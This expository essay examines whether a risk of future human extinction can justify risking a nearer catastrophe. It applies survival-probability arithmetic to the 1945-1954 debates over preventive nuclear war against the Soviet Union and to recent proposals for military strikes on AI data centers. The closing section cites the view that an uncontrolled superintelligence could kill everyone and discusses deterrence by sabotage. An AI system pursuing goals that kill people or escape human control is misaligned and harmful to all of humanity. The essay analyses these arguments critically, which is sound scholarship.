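# Can a Future Risk of Human Extinction Justify Hastening Another Catastrophe Now?

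## How the argument works and what it has to show

Some people argue that the possibility of future human extinction justifies causing, risking or hastening a different disaster now. After 1945, advocates of preventive war (war begun to stop a rival from becoming dangerous later) wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union before it had a large nuclear arsenal. More recently, some writers have defended military strikes on data centers to stop anyone from building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Others want to launch superintelligence early, accepting some chance that it kills everyone, because they expect it to save people who would otherwise die. The last two proposals oppose each other, but all three arguments have the same structure.

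An existential catastrophe is an event that kills all humans or permanently destroys humanity's prospects, and existential risk is the chance of one. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but leaves survivors who could recover. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord explains that an existential catastrophe rules out any later recovery, so an act that changes its probability has an expected value proportional to everything humanity might still achieve. Longtermists, who hold that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, give this point great weight.

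### The bare argument

1. A later catastrophe, L, is possible.
2. Some act, A, would lower the probability of L.
3. A would cause a nearer catastrophe, N, or would carry a risk of causing it.
4. L is worse than N.
5. Therefore A is justified.

The conclusion does not follow from the four premises. Premise 2 does not specify how much A lowers the probability of L, premise 3 does not specify how likely N is, and premise 4 compares the two disasters as if both were certain. For example, someone who burned down a city to destroy one badly run virus laboratory could satisfy all four premises. To reach the conclusion, an advocate needs estimates of these probabilities and some reason to think that nothing less drastic would work.

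### The survival test

The arithmetic is simplest when N and L are both extinction. Premise 4 is then hard to defend, because the two outcomes differ mainly in when they happen. A can still be worth doing if it raises the chance that neither happens.

Let p be the probability of L if nobody does A. Let q be the probability that A causes N, and let p′ be the probability of L if someone does A and humanity comes through it. Without A, humanity survives with probability 1 − p. With A it has to survive twice, first the act itself and then whatever remains of the later danger, so the two survival probabilities multiply. A improves the odds only if

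(1 − q)(1 − p′) > 1 − p.

Suppose p is 20% and q is 5%. If A cuts the probability of L to 15%, humanity survives with probability 0.95 × 0.85, or 80.75%, slightly more than the 80% without A. If A cuts it only to 18%, the probability of survival is 0.95 × 0.82, or 77.9%, so A makes extinction more likely. The break-even value of p′ is about 15.8%, so in the first case an error of one percentage point in an estimate could reverse the conclusion.

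Rearranging the inequality gives the largest risk that A may carry:

q < (p − p′) / (1 − p′).

The numerator is how much A reduces the later danger. If A doesn't reduce it at all, A fails at any q above zero, whether p is 20% or 90%, so a large p alone does not justify A.

Some people argue from a large p alone. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, describes what he calls the argument of dominant risk, which came up when physicists debated whether a new particle collider might destroy the Earth. One version, the "asteroid test", treats an artificial extinction risk as acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, which Kent puts at roughly one in a hundred million to one in a billion per year. But running a collider does not reduce the asteroid risk, so in the notation above p′ equals p, and the collider's risk adds to the asteroid's.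 Kent admits that many thoughtful people find the argument reasonable, but he sides with those who find it irrational, and the inequality supports his view.

A large p helps an advocate in one way, because it shrinks the denominator. Cutting L from 20% to 19% justifies a q of at most about 1.2%. Cutting it from 90% to 89% justifies a q of up to 9%, because the chance of survival rises from 10% to 11%, an increase of a tenth. If L is certain, any reduction justifies any q below 100%. An advocate therefore gains a great deal by persuading people that L is nearly inevitable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, relies on a case of this kind when he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. But even a patient who is certain to die has no reason to accept surgery that leaves the disease untouched.

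The test counts only survival. It leaves out the years people would have lived between the dates of N and L, which count against A, and any side benefits of A, such as cures for disease.

### When people would survive the nearer catastrophe

If N is a global catastrophe and humanity could recover from it, N no longer removes every chance of survival. What matters then is the probability of L after N has happened, p″, and the test becomes

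(1 − q)(1 − p′) + q(1 − p″) > 1 − p.

This test is much easier to pass. The act that failed above, with q at 5% and p′ at 18%, passes if N is instead a war that humanity survives in a weakened state, with p″ at 30%. The chance of long-term survival is then 0.779 + 0.035, or 81.4%.

The value of p″ deserves more attention than it usually gets, because a disaster that people survive can leave them more exposed to the next one. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that ruling out war between great powers might remove about a tenth of the coming century's existential risk, mostly by reducing other dangers. If A is itself a war, then q is 100% and A passes only if p″ is below p, so the advocate has to show that the world would be safer after the war than without it.

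The odds of survival also no longer settle the question, because the deaths N would cause must now be weighed against them. Suppose N would kill two billion of today's eight billion people and L would kill everyone then alive, with population otherwise constant. A would then reduce the expected number of deaths from 1.6 billion to about 1.56 billion. This small gain disappears if N would kill more than 3.2 billion.

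Whether A still looks attractive at that point depends on whose lives count. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist, or will exist whatever we do, matter in judging an act, so the choice depends mostly on comparing death tolls. On an impersonal view, the lives of all possible future people matter too, and an extra 1.4 percentage points of survival probability can outweigh almost any death toll. Kent roughly estimates that destroying the Earth today would mean the loss of 10<sup>17</sup> lives, about ten million times the present population, if humanity could otherwise have lasted another billion years at its current size. To find out which view people hold, he suggested asking whether it would be far worse if all of us died than if almost all of us did. He did not think the public had debated this enough for anyone to know the majority answer.

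### Reducing, postponing and hastening

The hardest thing to establish is often whether A lowers p or only changes the date of the catastrophe. Reducing a risk means lowering the probability that the catastrophe ever happens. An engineer who repairs a faulty missile-warning sensor reduces the risk of accidental nuclear war by preventing the false alarm it would have produced.

Postponing a risk delays a possible catastrophe without changing its total probability. In the model of *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), pausing science for a year delays the dangerous period by a year, but humanity still has to survive that same period.

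Hastening a catastrophe can mean causing it, making it more likely in the near term, or making it happen sooner than it otherwise would. Suppose scientists will run a fixed series of dangerous experiments, and somebody moves the whole series forward by a decade. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that moving the dates leaves the probability of catastrophe unchanged. It still has a drawback. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) compares bringing everything forward, including the end, to skipping a good early track on an album, because the listener reaches the better songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

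How much a delay matters depends on the kind of risk. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, such as being armed with nuclear weapons. Transition risk, which some authors call step risk, is a one-off risk from moving to a new condition, such as the first launch of a superintelligence. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the effective altruism website EA Forum, illustrates state risk with asteroids: an impact is more likely by 2030 than by 2029 because the period is longer. State risk is therefore a reason to leave the dangerous state quickly, but transition risk gives no general reason to hurry or delay.

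The hazard rate is the chance of a catastrophe in a given year, if none has happened yet. A constant hazard rate of 0.1% adds up to a 9.5% chance of catastrophe over a century and a 63% chance over a thousand years. Long-term survival therefore requires the hazard rate to fall eventually, and economists disagree about whether faster technological progress helps it fall.

Delaying a risk can also reduce it if people use the extra time to make the technology safer. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, guesses that each extra year of research on alignment (making an AI pursue the goals that people intend) lowers the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point. Using Ord's estimates, he puts the state risk from asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and the like at about 0.003 percentage points a year, so a year's delay would remove some 300 times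 more risk than it adds. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other new technologies add roughly 8% over the century, or 0.08 percentage points a year if it were spread evenly. Even with these included, a year's delay would remove more risk than it adds. McAleese calls his own figures very uncertain, and the conclusion depends on the one-point guess, because a delay in which alignment researchers made no progress would only add state risk.

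### Four meanings of "self-defeating"

Critics often call the argument self-defeating, meaning that it makes things worse by its own standard. Adams (1989) sets out the terms the philosopher Derek Parfit developed for such charges. A theory is self-defeating if following it, or trying to follow it, is not the most effective way to achieve its aims. The failure is direct if it comes from doing what the theory recommends, and indirect if it comes from trying to follow the theory or from being disposed to. It can also be individual or collective, depending on whether the harm arises when one person follows the theory or only when everyone does. In debates about catastrophe, critics use the term "self-defeating" for at least four separate complaints.

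One objection is that A causes the very loss that its advocates fear, as in the remark attributed to Otto von Bismarck that preventive war is suicide for fear of death. This is a claim about the size of q. A patient can die from an operation meant to save their life, and agreeing to it may still have been sensible.

Another complaint is that A leaves L in place. For example, a state bombs a rival's laboratory, the rival rebuilds it underground, and the danger returns ten years later. In this case p′ is close to p, so even a small q is too large. The complaint can hold even if A is not especially dangerous, as long as its effect is temporary.

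Critics also object that the same reasoning can justify the opposite act, or a rival's act. Fear of extinction can support rushing to build superintelligence or, equally, bombing the people who build it. If one government may strike first because its rival might become dangerous, so may the rival. A government known to reason this way can provoke an attack even if it never strikes, which makes the reasoning indirectly self-defeating in Parfit's sense. An advocate can answer the objection about opposite acts by showing that the probabilities favor one of them. The objection about rivals is harder to answer, because q must include the rival's likely response, and an advocate who leaves it out underestimates the danger.

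Finally, even if A is acceptable when only one actor does it, it may be disastrous if everyone reasons the same way. Suppose ten governments carry out the act that just passed, with q at 5% and L cut from 20% to 15%. Each attempt carries an independent 5% risk, and the nine later attempts reduce L no further. The chance of survival drops from 80% to about 51%, although each government's act would have passed the test had it acted alone.

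### Questions for every case

The argument needs an estimate of how likely N is, but advocates tend to have a vivid account of L and only a rough figure for the danger of their own remedy. Kent examines a figure attributed to the physicist Arthur Compton, who reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that calculation had put it slightly lower. Kent found no basis for such a figure in the Los Alamos analysis. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought that Compton had made it up and that it was far too high. Even a tiny probability may not be negligible. The collider physicists' main bound of two in a hundred million, multiplied by the six billion people then alive, allowed for 120 expected deaths.

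Does A avert L, or only postpone it? If it postpones L, somebody has to say what people will do with the extra time.

The survival test compares A only with inaction, but people usually have other options. A harmless policy that cut L from 20% to 16% would give an 84% chance of survival, which is better than the 80.75% from the earlier act. McAleese makes a similar comparison when he discusses hurrying superintelligence so that it arrives before other dangerous technologies and can protect people from them. Hurrying leaves less time for alignment research. Slowing the other technologies would produce the same order of arrival without losing that time, if governments could coordinate well enough to do it.

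Patients consent to their own surgery, but most of the people N would kill have not agreed to it. Kent imagines an industry that kills 10,000 people a year who never chose the risk, and that defends itself by noting how many die of natural causes anyway. Few would accept that defense. Future generations complicate the question of who bears the risk, since they have the most to lose from L and, as Ord remarked to Fitch, they cannot vote.

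It also matters who decides. Kent objected that physicists and administrators with a stake in the collider had in effect set the acceptable level of risk themselves, and he wanted society to agree on limits well before anyone proposed an experiment. Deciding is harder still when several actors could each do A alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that if each acts on its own judgment, even well-meaning actors will do A more often than is best. Suppose that A is worth doing only if q is below 5.9%, that the true figure is 10%, and that ten governments estimate it honestly but with errors. Even if nine correctly hold back, the one with the lowest estimate may put q below 5.9% and do A, and the result affects everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that actors in this position defer more to one another,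 though, as *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out in reply, they concede that the historical record does not clearly support the principle.

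## Preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union, 1945 to 1954

For four years after the bombing of Hiroshima, until the first Soviet test in August 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, had predicted that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb before 1965, if ever, and many people believed him. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell correctly predicted in the House of Lords in November 1945 that the Soviets would need only a few years, and that far stronger fusion bombs would come later. Both countries had tested fusion weapons by the end of 1953.

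If Russell's date was correct, there would be a short period in which the United States had atomic bombs and the Soviet Union did not. Some people concluded that the two countries should go to war during that period.

### The argument

Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, finds that Russell's version of the case rests on a utilitarian calculation that a small one-sided nuclear war now is a lesser evil than an immensely larger two-sided one later. The argument, with the assumptions it needs, is as follows.

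1. The Soviet Union will soon have atomic bombs.
2. Once both sides have them, they will probably fight an atomic war sooner or later.
3. That war would be far worse than one fought while only the United States has bombs.
4. The United States would win the earlier war quickly, and its victory would prevent the later one.
5. The only other way to avoid the later war is to submit to Soviet rule, which would be worse than either war.
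6. Therefore the United States should fight now.

Because the act is itself a war, it passes the survival test only if it leaves the world safer. Premise 4, that it would do so, was probably false.

The United States had two atomic bombs in 1945, nine in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and at most fifty in 1948. In exercises in 1947, nearly half of its strategic bombers failed to take off. In a mock night raid on Dayton, Ohio, in 1948, no bomber completed its mission as planned. An official study in 1949, the Harmon report, concluded that even a hundred accurately placed bombs could not stop the Red Army from moving west. Lackey therefore thinks that a preventive war in 1948 would have massacred Russian civilians and ended with Soviet troops occupying all of continental Western Europe, the outcome Russell most wanted to avoid.

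When someone asked Russell in 1948 why he expected a quick victory, he replied that people who knew had told him so. He had no way to check their estimate, because the size of the stockpile was one of the best-kept secrets of the period.

### What Russell proposed

Russell famously opposed the First World War, but he had never rejected all wars. He supported the war against Hitler, and he thought another might be justified if it established a world government strong enough to prevent further wars. In a private letter of September 1945, he wrote that the world could be saved only by an American war on Russia within two years, followed by a world empire based on the atomic bomb. He added that he "should not dream of advocating" it.

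The next month, in the magazine *Cavalcade*, he came close to doing so. He proposed a confederation of nations that would invite the Soviet Union to join. If the Soviets still refused after time to reflect, he wrote, war would be justified, and a pretext "would not be difficult to find."

In 1946 the United States offered the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control and abolished atomic weapons. The Soviet Union rejected it, and Russell wanted the West to threaten the Soviets with war until they agreed. He usually said the threat would work. In a January 1948 article he called Soviet agreement "highly probable", and thought that if the Soviets refused, a war within the next year or two might be short enough to avoid "utter ruin".

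His optimism faded that year. After the Communist coup in Czechoslovakia in February, he still recommended the threat but gave no opinion on whether it would succeed. In May he wrote to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in Berkeley, that he did not expect the Russians to yield without war. He thought the war might leave Western Europe lost to civilization for centuries but would still be worthwhile.

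In November, with West Berlin under Soviet blockade, Russell spoke at Westminster School in London. Asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war, he answered that unless Soviet policy changed, there were three possibilities: war before the Soviets had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. He dismissed submission as unthinkable and said the choice between the two wars seemed clear to him. Newspapers reported that he had called for an atomic war, which he denied.

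Scholars still dispute whether Russell advocated preventive war. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes an outright call for war from an ultimatum that is expected to succeed and an ultimatum that is expected to be refused. In his view, Russell's public statements of 1945 to 1947 were ultimatums he expected to succeed, only the letter to Marseille proposed one he expected to be refused, and Russell never called for war outright.

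In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, the philosopher David Blitz denies that making a conditional threat counts as advocating preventive war. He compares it to a police officer warning a suspect that he may face the death penalty unless he confesses. The officer wants a confession, not an execution. Blitz argues that Russell's critics forgot his first preference, which was for the Soviets to accept international control without a war.

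Lackey judges Russell more harshly. He thinks the difference between a conditional and an unconditional call for war "virtually dissolves" because the ultimatum demanded that the Soviet Union give up its sovereignty. Perkins replies that the Soviets would have lost only the right to arm and make war, and could have kept their form of government. But a state that expects its neighbors to attack may not be reassured by keeping its form of government if it can't arm itself.

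The distinction between advocating war and advocating the threat of war matters more for judging Russell's honesty than for judging the policy. In a letter to *The Nation* in October 1953, he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war a "Communist invention". When a BBC interviewer asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, he said that this was entirely true and that he did not repent of it, but that he had not advocated a nuclear war. Whatever Russell hoped for, if the Soviets had an 80% chance of giving way, the threat carried a 20% risk of war. Blitz argues that the likelihood of the West having to carry out the threat does not decide whether making it was justified. That may be right for some moral theories, but an argument from expected value needs this probability. Russell said in the BBC interview that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared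 to have your bluff called", and that he would have gone through with it.

Russell may also have overestimated the chance of success. George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containing Soviet expansion patiently rather than confronting it, warned in 1947 that threats could leave the Kremlin unable to back down even when doing so made sense. Blitz considers it a weakness that Russell never answered this warning. Lackey suspects that the ultimatum alone might have led the Red Army to invade Western Europe.

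### Von Neumann, the war planners and Eisenhower

John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, reportedly favored attacking the Soviet Union without first issuing an ultimatum. He is supposed to have said that if people proposed bombing the Soviets tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if they said five o'clock, he would ask why not one. The remark comes from an article by Clay Blair in *Life* magazine in February 1957, the month von Neumann died, so he had no chance to confirm or correct it. Later biographers repeated it.

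Whether or not he said it, the reasoning is valid if war is certain and the enemy grows stronger every day, because waiting then only means fighting a stronger enemy. If war is not certain, it may never come, and that is a reason to wait.

The Pentagon drew up secret war plans in these years, including BROILER and TROJAN. Perkins, drawing on a history by Michio Kaku and Daniel Axelrod, says that the plans featured surprise nuclear attacks on the Soviet Union and treats them as evidence that the Defense Department advocated preventive war. That conclusion seems too strong, because military staffs prepare for many wars that their governments have no intention of starting. Some officials did want a war. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, publicly favored starting one to bring about peace, and the government disowned his speech.

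President Dwight Eisenhower raised the question privately in September 1953, a month after the first Soviet test of a fusion bomb. In a memorandum to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, collected in the State Department's *United States National Security Policy*, he considered what would follow if the Soviets refused every workable scheme for controlling atomic weapons. The United States would have to be ready at all times to inflict more damage than it could expect to suffer. This would deter an attack, but if the contest went on indefinitely, he thought, its cost would drive the country to war or into some form of dictatorship. Americans would then have to consider whether their duty to future generations required them to start the war at the most favorable moment.

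Unlike Russell, he included the loss of freedom at home in the disaster he feared, and he saw the pressure for war as coming from the expense of deterrence, which he expected to work. He also raised preventive war only as a question in the memorandum, without committing himself to it, and his later decisions went against it.

### Why neither president attacked

In April 1950 President Truman's advisers argued against preventive war in NSC 68, a policy paper that shaped American strategy for years. They judged that an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. They also thought a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans, and that many people abroad would doubt whether the war was just. They expected these doubts to make it hard to build a satisfactory international order, and thought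 victory would bring the United States little closer to winning the ideological conflict. In September Truman told the public that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

*Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a University of Maryland study for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, gives most weight to Americans' moral aversion to starting wars in explaining why the United States did not attack. It also credits Kennan's judgment that Stalin would take fewer risks than Hitler. That judgment undercut an analogy Russell relied on heavily, that appeasement would fail with Stalin because it had failed with Hitler.

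The moral explanation is plausible, but a simpler one for the early years is that the United States had too few bombs and working bombers for Truman to fight the war that Russell imagined. By the time it had enough, the Soviet Union had bombs too, although for some years it had few means of reaching American cities.

Eisenhower's objections were partly practical. At Pittsburgh in 1950, he complained that nobody had explained "how war prevents war", or how to get around the fact that wars create the conditions for more wars (quoted in johnw's newsletter history of the period, *Project Solarium III*). In January 1954, four months after his memorandum to Dulles, he told Congress, "We will not be aggressors", according to the National Park Service's history of his presidency. At a press conference that August, he said that a war that left several cities in ruins could not be called preventive.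 By the end of the year, his administration had formally rejected preventive war as a policy.

### "Suicide for fear of death"

English-speaking writers often quote Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, as saying that preventive war is like committing suicide for fear of death. The line appears to come from a speech to the Reichstag on February 9, 1876. Bismarck imagined asking the deputies to attack Germany's neighbors because those neighbors might, but would not necessarily, attack in a few years. He called this, roughly, suicide out of worry about death. The popular wording is a later condensation of that passage.

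The suicide comparison works well in that setting, because someone who starts a war to avoid one that might not happen exchanges a possible loss for a certain one. It works less well if the later war would be much worse. Suppose a war now would kill 10 million people and a later one would kill 300 million. If fighting now removed the danger completely, it would save lives on average whenever the chance of the later war was above about 3.3%. In the early 1950s Russell put the odds of war at six to four, which is far above that threshold, so the comparison fails on his assumptions. It fails completely if the later war is certain.

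The two wars that Bismarck had to compare differed far less in size than an atomic war with bombs on one side and one with bombs on both. In 1875 his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, wanted to attack France before it recovered from its defeat by Germany, and estimated that waiting until 1877 would mean losing another 100,000 German soldiers. Comparing preventive war to suicide also doesn't fit 1948, because most of the dead in an American preventive war would have been Russians and Western Europeans, and nobody proposed to ask for their consent.

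Bismarck had a better argument against preventive war than his metaphor. An attacker can win on the battlefield and still end up less secure, because the defeated state rearms and seeks revenge while other states combine against the attacker (Silverstone 2016, *Haunted by the Preventive War Paradox*). Britain began to respond this way in 1875, when the German press had only discussed attacking France. Queen Victoria compared Bismarck to Napoleon, and Benjamin Disraeli, the British prime minister, had his foreign secretary explore an alliance with Russia to contain Germany.

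In 1887 Moltke proposed attacking Russia that winter. Bismarck refused again, although he accepted that Germany would probably win. He argued that even a victory would leave Germany between two defeated powers that hated it.

This objection applies to 1948 more strongly than the suicide comparison does. In the example above, suppose the chance of a later war is 60% without a preventive war and 58% after one, because a surviving Soviet government would want revenge and would rebuild. Fighting now would then save 6 million lives on average in the later war but kill 10 million people immediately. Robert Gates, the American defense secretary under Presidents Bush and Obama, reasoned similarly about Iran. According to Silverstone, he thought bombing Iran's nuclear sites would delay its program by only a year or two and guarantee that it went on to build weapons.

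Two pieces of evidence complicate the paradox. Germany and Japan became allies of the countries that defeated them in 1945, so revenge is not inevitable. But the victors occupied and rebuilt both countries, and in 1948 the United States had no prospect of doing that in the Soviet Union. Germany did eventually fight France and Russia together, in 1914, which could be taken as evidence that Moltke had been right to want an earlier war, although the fear of an inevitable conflict that had driven his proposals also helped bring about the war of 1914.

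### A permission that rivals would share

The philosopher Michael Walzer discusses a much older form of Russell's argument in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). European governments once defended preventive wars by arguing that the balance of power was worth protecting and that fighting early was less destructive than fighting late. Walzer replies that power shifts constantly, so the rule would license endless wars. He allows a state to strike first only if its enemy clearly intends to harm it and is actively preparing to, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. (He makes a separate exception for what he calls supreme emergencies.) By this test, a strike on the Soviet Union in 1948 would not have been justified, because although it was developing a bomb, there was little sign that it meant to use one on the West.

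David Luban's article *Preventive War* (2004) considers what would happen if every state accepted a rule permitting preventive war. States often have rivals who might become dangerous, and they judge distant threats badly. The rule would let both sides of a rivalry attack, and each would have a further reason to go first because it would know that the other was also permitted to. In 1948 the rule would have applied to Stalin as well as Truman. The United States had few atomic bombs but was building more, so a Soviet planner could have argued that the best time to take Western Europe was immediately. The Office of Net Assessment study similarly warns that a major power's talk of preemption can set dangerous precedents, and cites Japan's surprise attack on Russia in 1904 as an example.

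Luban accepts that a permission for preventive war can be narrow, and would allow such a war against a militaristic state with a violent ideology, a record of acting on it and a growing ability to do harm. Many people in 1948 would have said that Stalin's government fitted that description exactly, so his exception may revive the original argument. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane, also writing in 2004, proposed that governments should have to make their case to other states beforehand and face penalties if it later turned out to be wrong. But heading off a threat may destroy the evidence that it existed, a problem noted in the Pentagon study. If an American war had prevented a Soviet attack, nobody could have confirmed afterwards that the attack would have happened.

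Russell's version contains a better reply to Luban's objection, which assumes many independent states. Russell wanted the war to lead to a world government with a monopoly of force, and if it did, no rival would be left to copy the precedent.

But this makes premise 4 even harder to satisfy. The victor would have had to stop the Soviet Union and every later country that tried to build a bomb, which in practice would have included Britain, France and China. Russell seems to have understood this. He said at Westminster School that the Western alliance would have to impose itself on the whole world and remain uniquely powerful until the world had learned better. He had presented a single short war, but it might have been the first of several. Advocates of military strikes on data centers have the same problem with the second and third countries to build one.

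### What eighty years without the war can show

The two-sided nuclear war that Russell expected has not happened. That single outcome does not prove he misjudged the odds, just as a die landing on six does not prove that someone was wrong to say it probably would not.

The absence of war counts against some estimates more than others. Suppose someone in 1949 gave equal credence to two views, one putting the chance of war at 60% and the other at 10%. After no war, their credence in the first view should fall from 50% to about 31%. If the first view had put the chance at 99%, their credence in it should fall to about 1%. The long peace is therefore strong evidence against the view that war was inevitable, which the reasoning in von Neumann's reported remark requires, and much weaker evidence against Russell's estimate of six to four.

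Annual rates lead to a similar conclusion. If the risk of nuclear war had been 5% a year throughout the 77 years since the first Soviet test, the chance of avoiding one would have been about 2%. At 1% a year it would have been about 46%, so the record is compatible with a yearly risk that most people would find alarming. A selection effect also partly excuses high estimates, since nobody would be left to consider the question if a war had killed everyone. The excuse is only partial because most of the wars people feared would have left survivors.

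Near misses give some reason to think that the risk was substantial. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, officers on a Soviet submarine reportedly discussed firing a nuclear torpedo while under pressure from American depth charges. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was false. Incidents like these are hard to turn into a probability, because nobody knows what would have happened if people had acted differently. If Petrov had reported a real attack, his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond.

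The argument for preventive war fails mainly because a war in 1948 would not have ended the danger of a later one. American officials could have known this at the time from their own stockpile and exercises. A high risk of the later war doesn't rescue the argument. With the death tolls used above, even a 10% chance of it would have been enough to justify an earlier war that ended the danger.

Premise 5 was also doubtful from the start, and later events weakened it further. In an article of April 1948, Russell ranked a stable division of the world between the two sides as the best realistic outcome, but he thought it unlikely. Such a division lasted for decades, until the Soviet system collapsed without a war between the two sides. Russell had even described a way to bring it about, in the same *Cavalcade* article in which he threatened the Soviet Union with war. He proposed that the United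 States keep its bombs for the time being and protect any country that joined its alliance and agreed not to build its own. He thought this would probably secure peace and do far less harm than another war. Perkins notes that the proposal came four years before NATO.

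## Military strikes to stop superintelligent AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known proposal for strikes on data centers in a March 2023 article in *Time*. A week earlier, an open letter had asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Yudkowsky thought this was far too short because he expected a superintelligence built under current conditions to kill everyone on Earth, and guessed that learning to build one safely could take thirty years or more.

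### What the *Time* article proposed

Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on new large training runs, the long computations that produce the most capable AI systems. Governments would shut down the big computer clusters used for them, track every specialized chip sold, and cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a system. They would lower the cap over the years, because better training methods achieve the same result with less computing power. The ban would also apply to governments and armies.

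He also described how to enforce the ban. If intelligence suggested that a country outside the agreement was building a computing cluster, governments should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the ban, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He argued that diplomats should say openly that preventing extinction by AI matters more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that the allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of such an exchange if that was necessary to make large training runs less likely.

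The nuclear danger in the article comes from how the target might retaliate, although some people took the article as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky (2026) says in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that there is no reason to use a nuclear weapon on a data center, because a conventional missile is enough. He calls the taboo against first use of nuclear weapons one of the great triumphs of the period since the Second World War. He also objects to the common summary that he wanted to bomb data centers, which he thinks suggests a campaign against the industry as it stands. His article described states defending an existing ban after diplomacy had failed.

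That correction is fair, but the proposal's airstrike clause still covers countries that never joined the agreement, so a state could be attacked for breaking a rule it had not accepted. Defenders compared this to biological weapons, arguing that members of the convention banning them might well consider force against a country that stayed out and then built an arsenal.

### The case for announcing the threat

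In his later essay, published in April 2026, Yudkowsky described the treaty slightly differently. States would gather the expensive chips that train and run large AIs into a limited number of data centers and allow the chips to be used only under international supervision.

Yudkowsky's main example is North Korea, which he says has around 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built a data center that nobody could inspect, he thinks diplomats should tell its government that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that they will destroy the data center with conventional weapons unless the government shuts it down. If the government refused, he thinks they should carry out the threat. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since its leaders probably know how badly that would end for them. But he would not let fear of a nuclear attack stop the other powers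 from enforcing a ban that protects everyone.

He wants them to announce all this well in advance, so that other governments know exactly what would bring an airstrike and can avoid it. Wars often start because one government fails to predict what another will do. According to one account he cites, Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he read Britain's polite diplomatic warnings himself and took them for weakness. Saddam Hussein is thought to have made a similar mistake before invading Kuwait in 1990.

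The argument is sound for a government that would rather give up its data center than have it destroyed. But a public threat also gives a determined government a reason to build underground or spread its chips over many small sites. The threat may make it harder for a government to back down, as Kennan warned about the Kremlin.

North Korea is also a favorable example because, in Yudkowsky's scenario, the United States and China are on the same side and the offender is a small, isolated state. He asks whether the great powers could enforce a ban they already agree on. In recent proposals for strikes, the great powers threaten each other instead.

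### Proposals with other aims

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a state with a large enough lead in AI could dominate every other state, and that a state racing for such a lead might lose control of what it built. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, and if everyone expects sabotage, nobody gains by making the bid. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear attacks in the Cold War.

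The sabotage could start with covert cyberattacks and escalate. They wrote that some leaders might consider physically attacking data centers if milder measures failed, but that this would probably be unnecessary. They also suggested building large data centers far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a Time article that presents the same idea to general readers, urges the United States to warn that it will retaliate against any destabilizing AI project, and to expand its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

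*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that the great powers already deter each other in this way, and that governments should try to make such deterrence stronger and more stable. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that these two claims are easy to confuse. The first could be false even if the second is good advice. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post about the strategy, praised the document for being frank about missiles but complained that it kept presenting desired outcomes as inevitable, as if to create a self-fulfilling prophecy.

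The third proposal comes from *Superpowers and AGI*, a paper published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It examines how the United States or China might gain or lose power as artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. AGI is AI that matches humans across nearly all intellectual work. The paper's lead author, Jacob Stokes, who served on the national security staff under President Obama, thinks China might make a surprise breakthrough and reach AGI first, although American companies currently lead by some months.

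Stokes says a country that had fallen behind could steal the leader's technology. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, he also considers sabotage through infiltration or cyberattack, and suggests that a cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. His last option, which he calls the most dangerous, is to destroy data centers with missiles and bombs, possibly before China has AGI. He wants officials to weigh the risk that this would start a general war. For now, he recommends that agencies such as the Defense Department work out which facilities they would attack, with which weapons, and what intelligence would justify an attack.

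### Extinction or a rival's lead

Yudkowsky fears extinction no matter who builds the superintelligence, while CNAS is worried about China getting ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* covers both dangers, but its remedy is designed mainly for the second, since it lets every state keep developing AI as long as none makes a bid for dominance.

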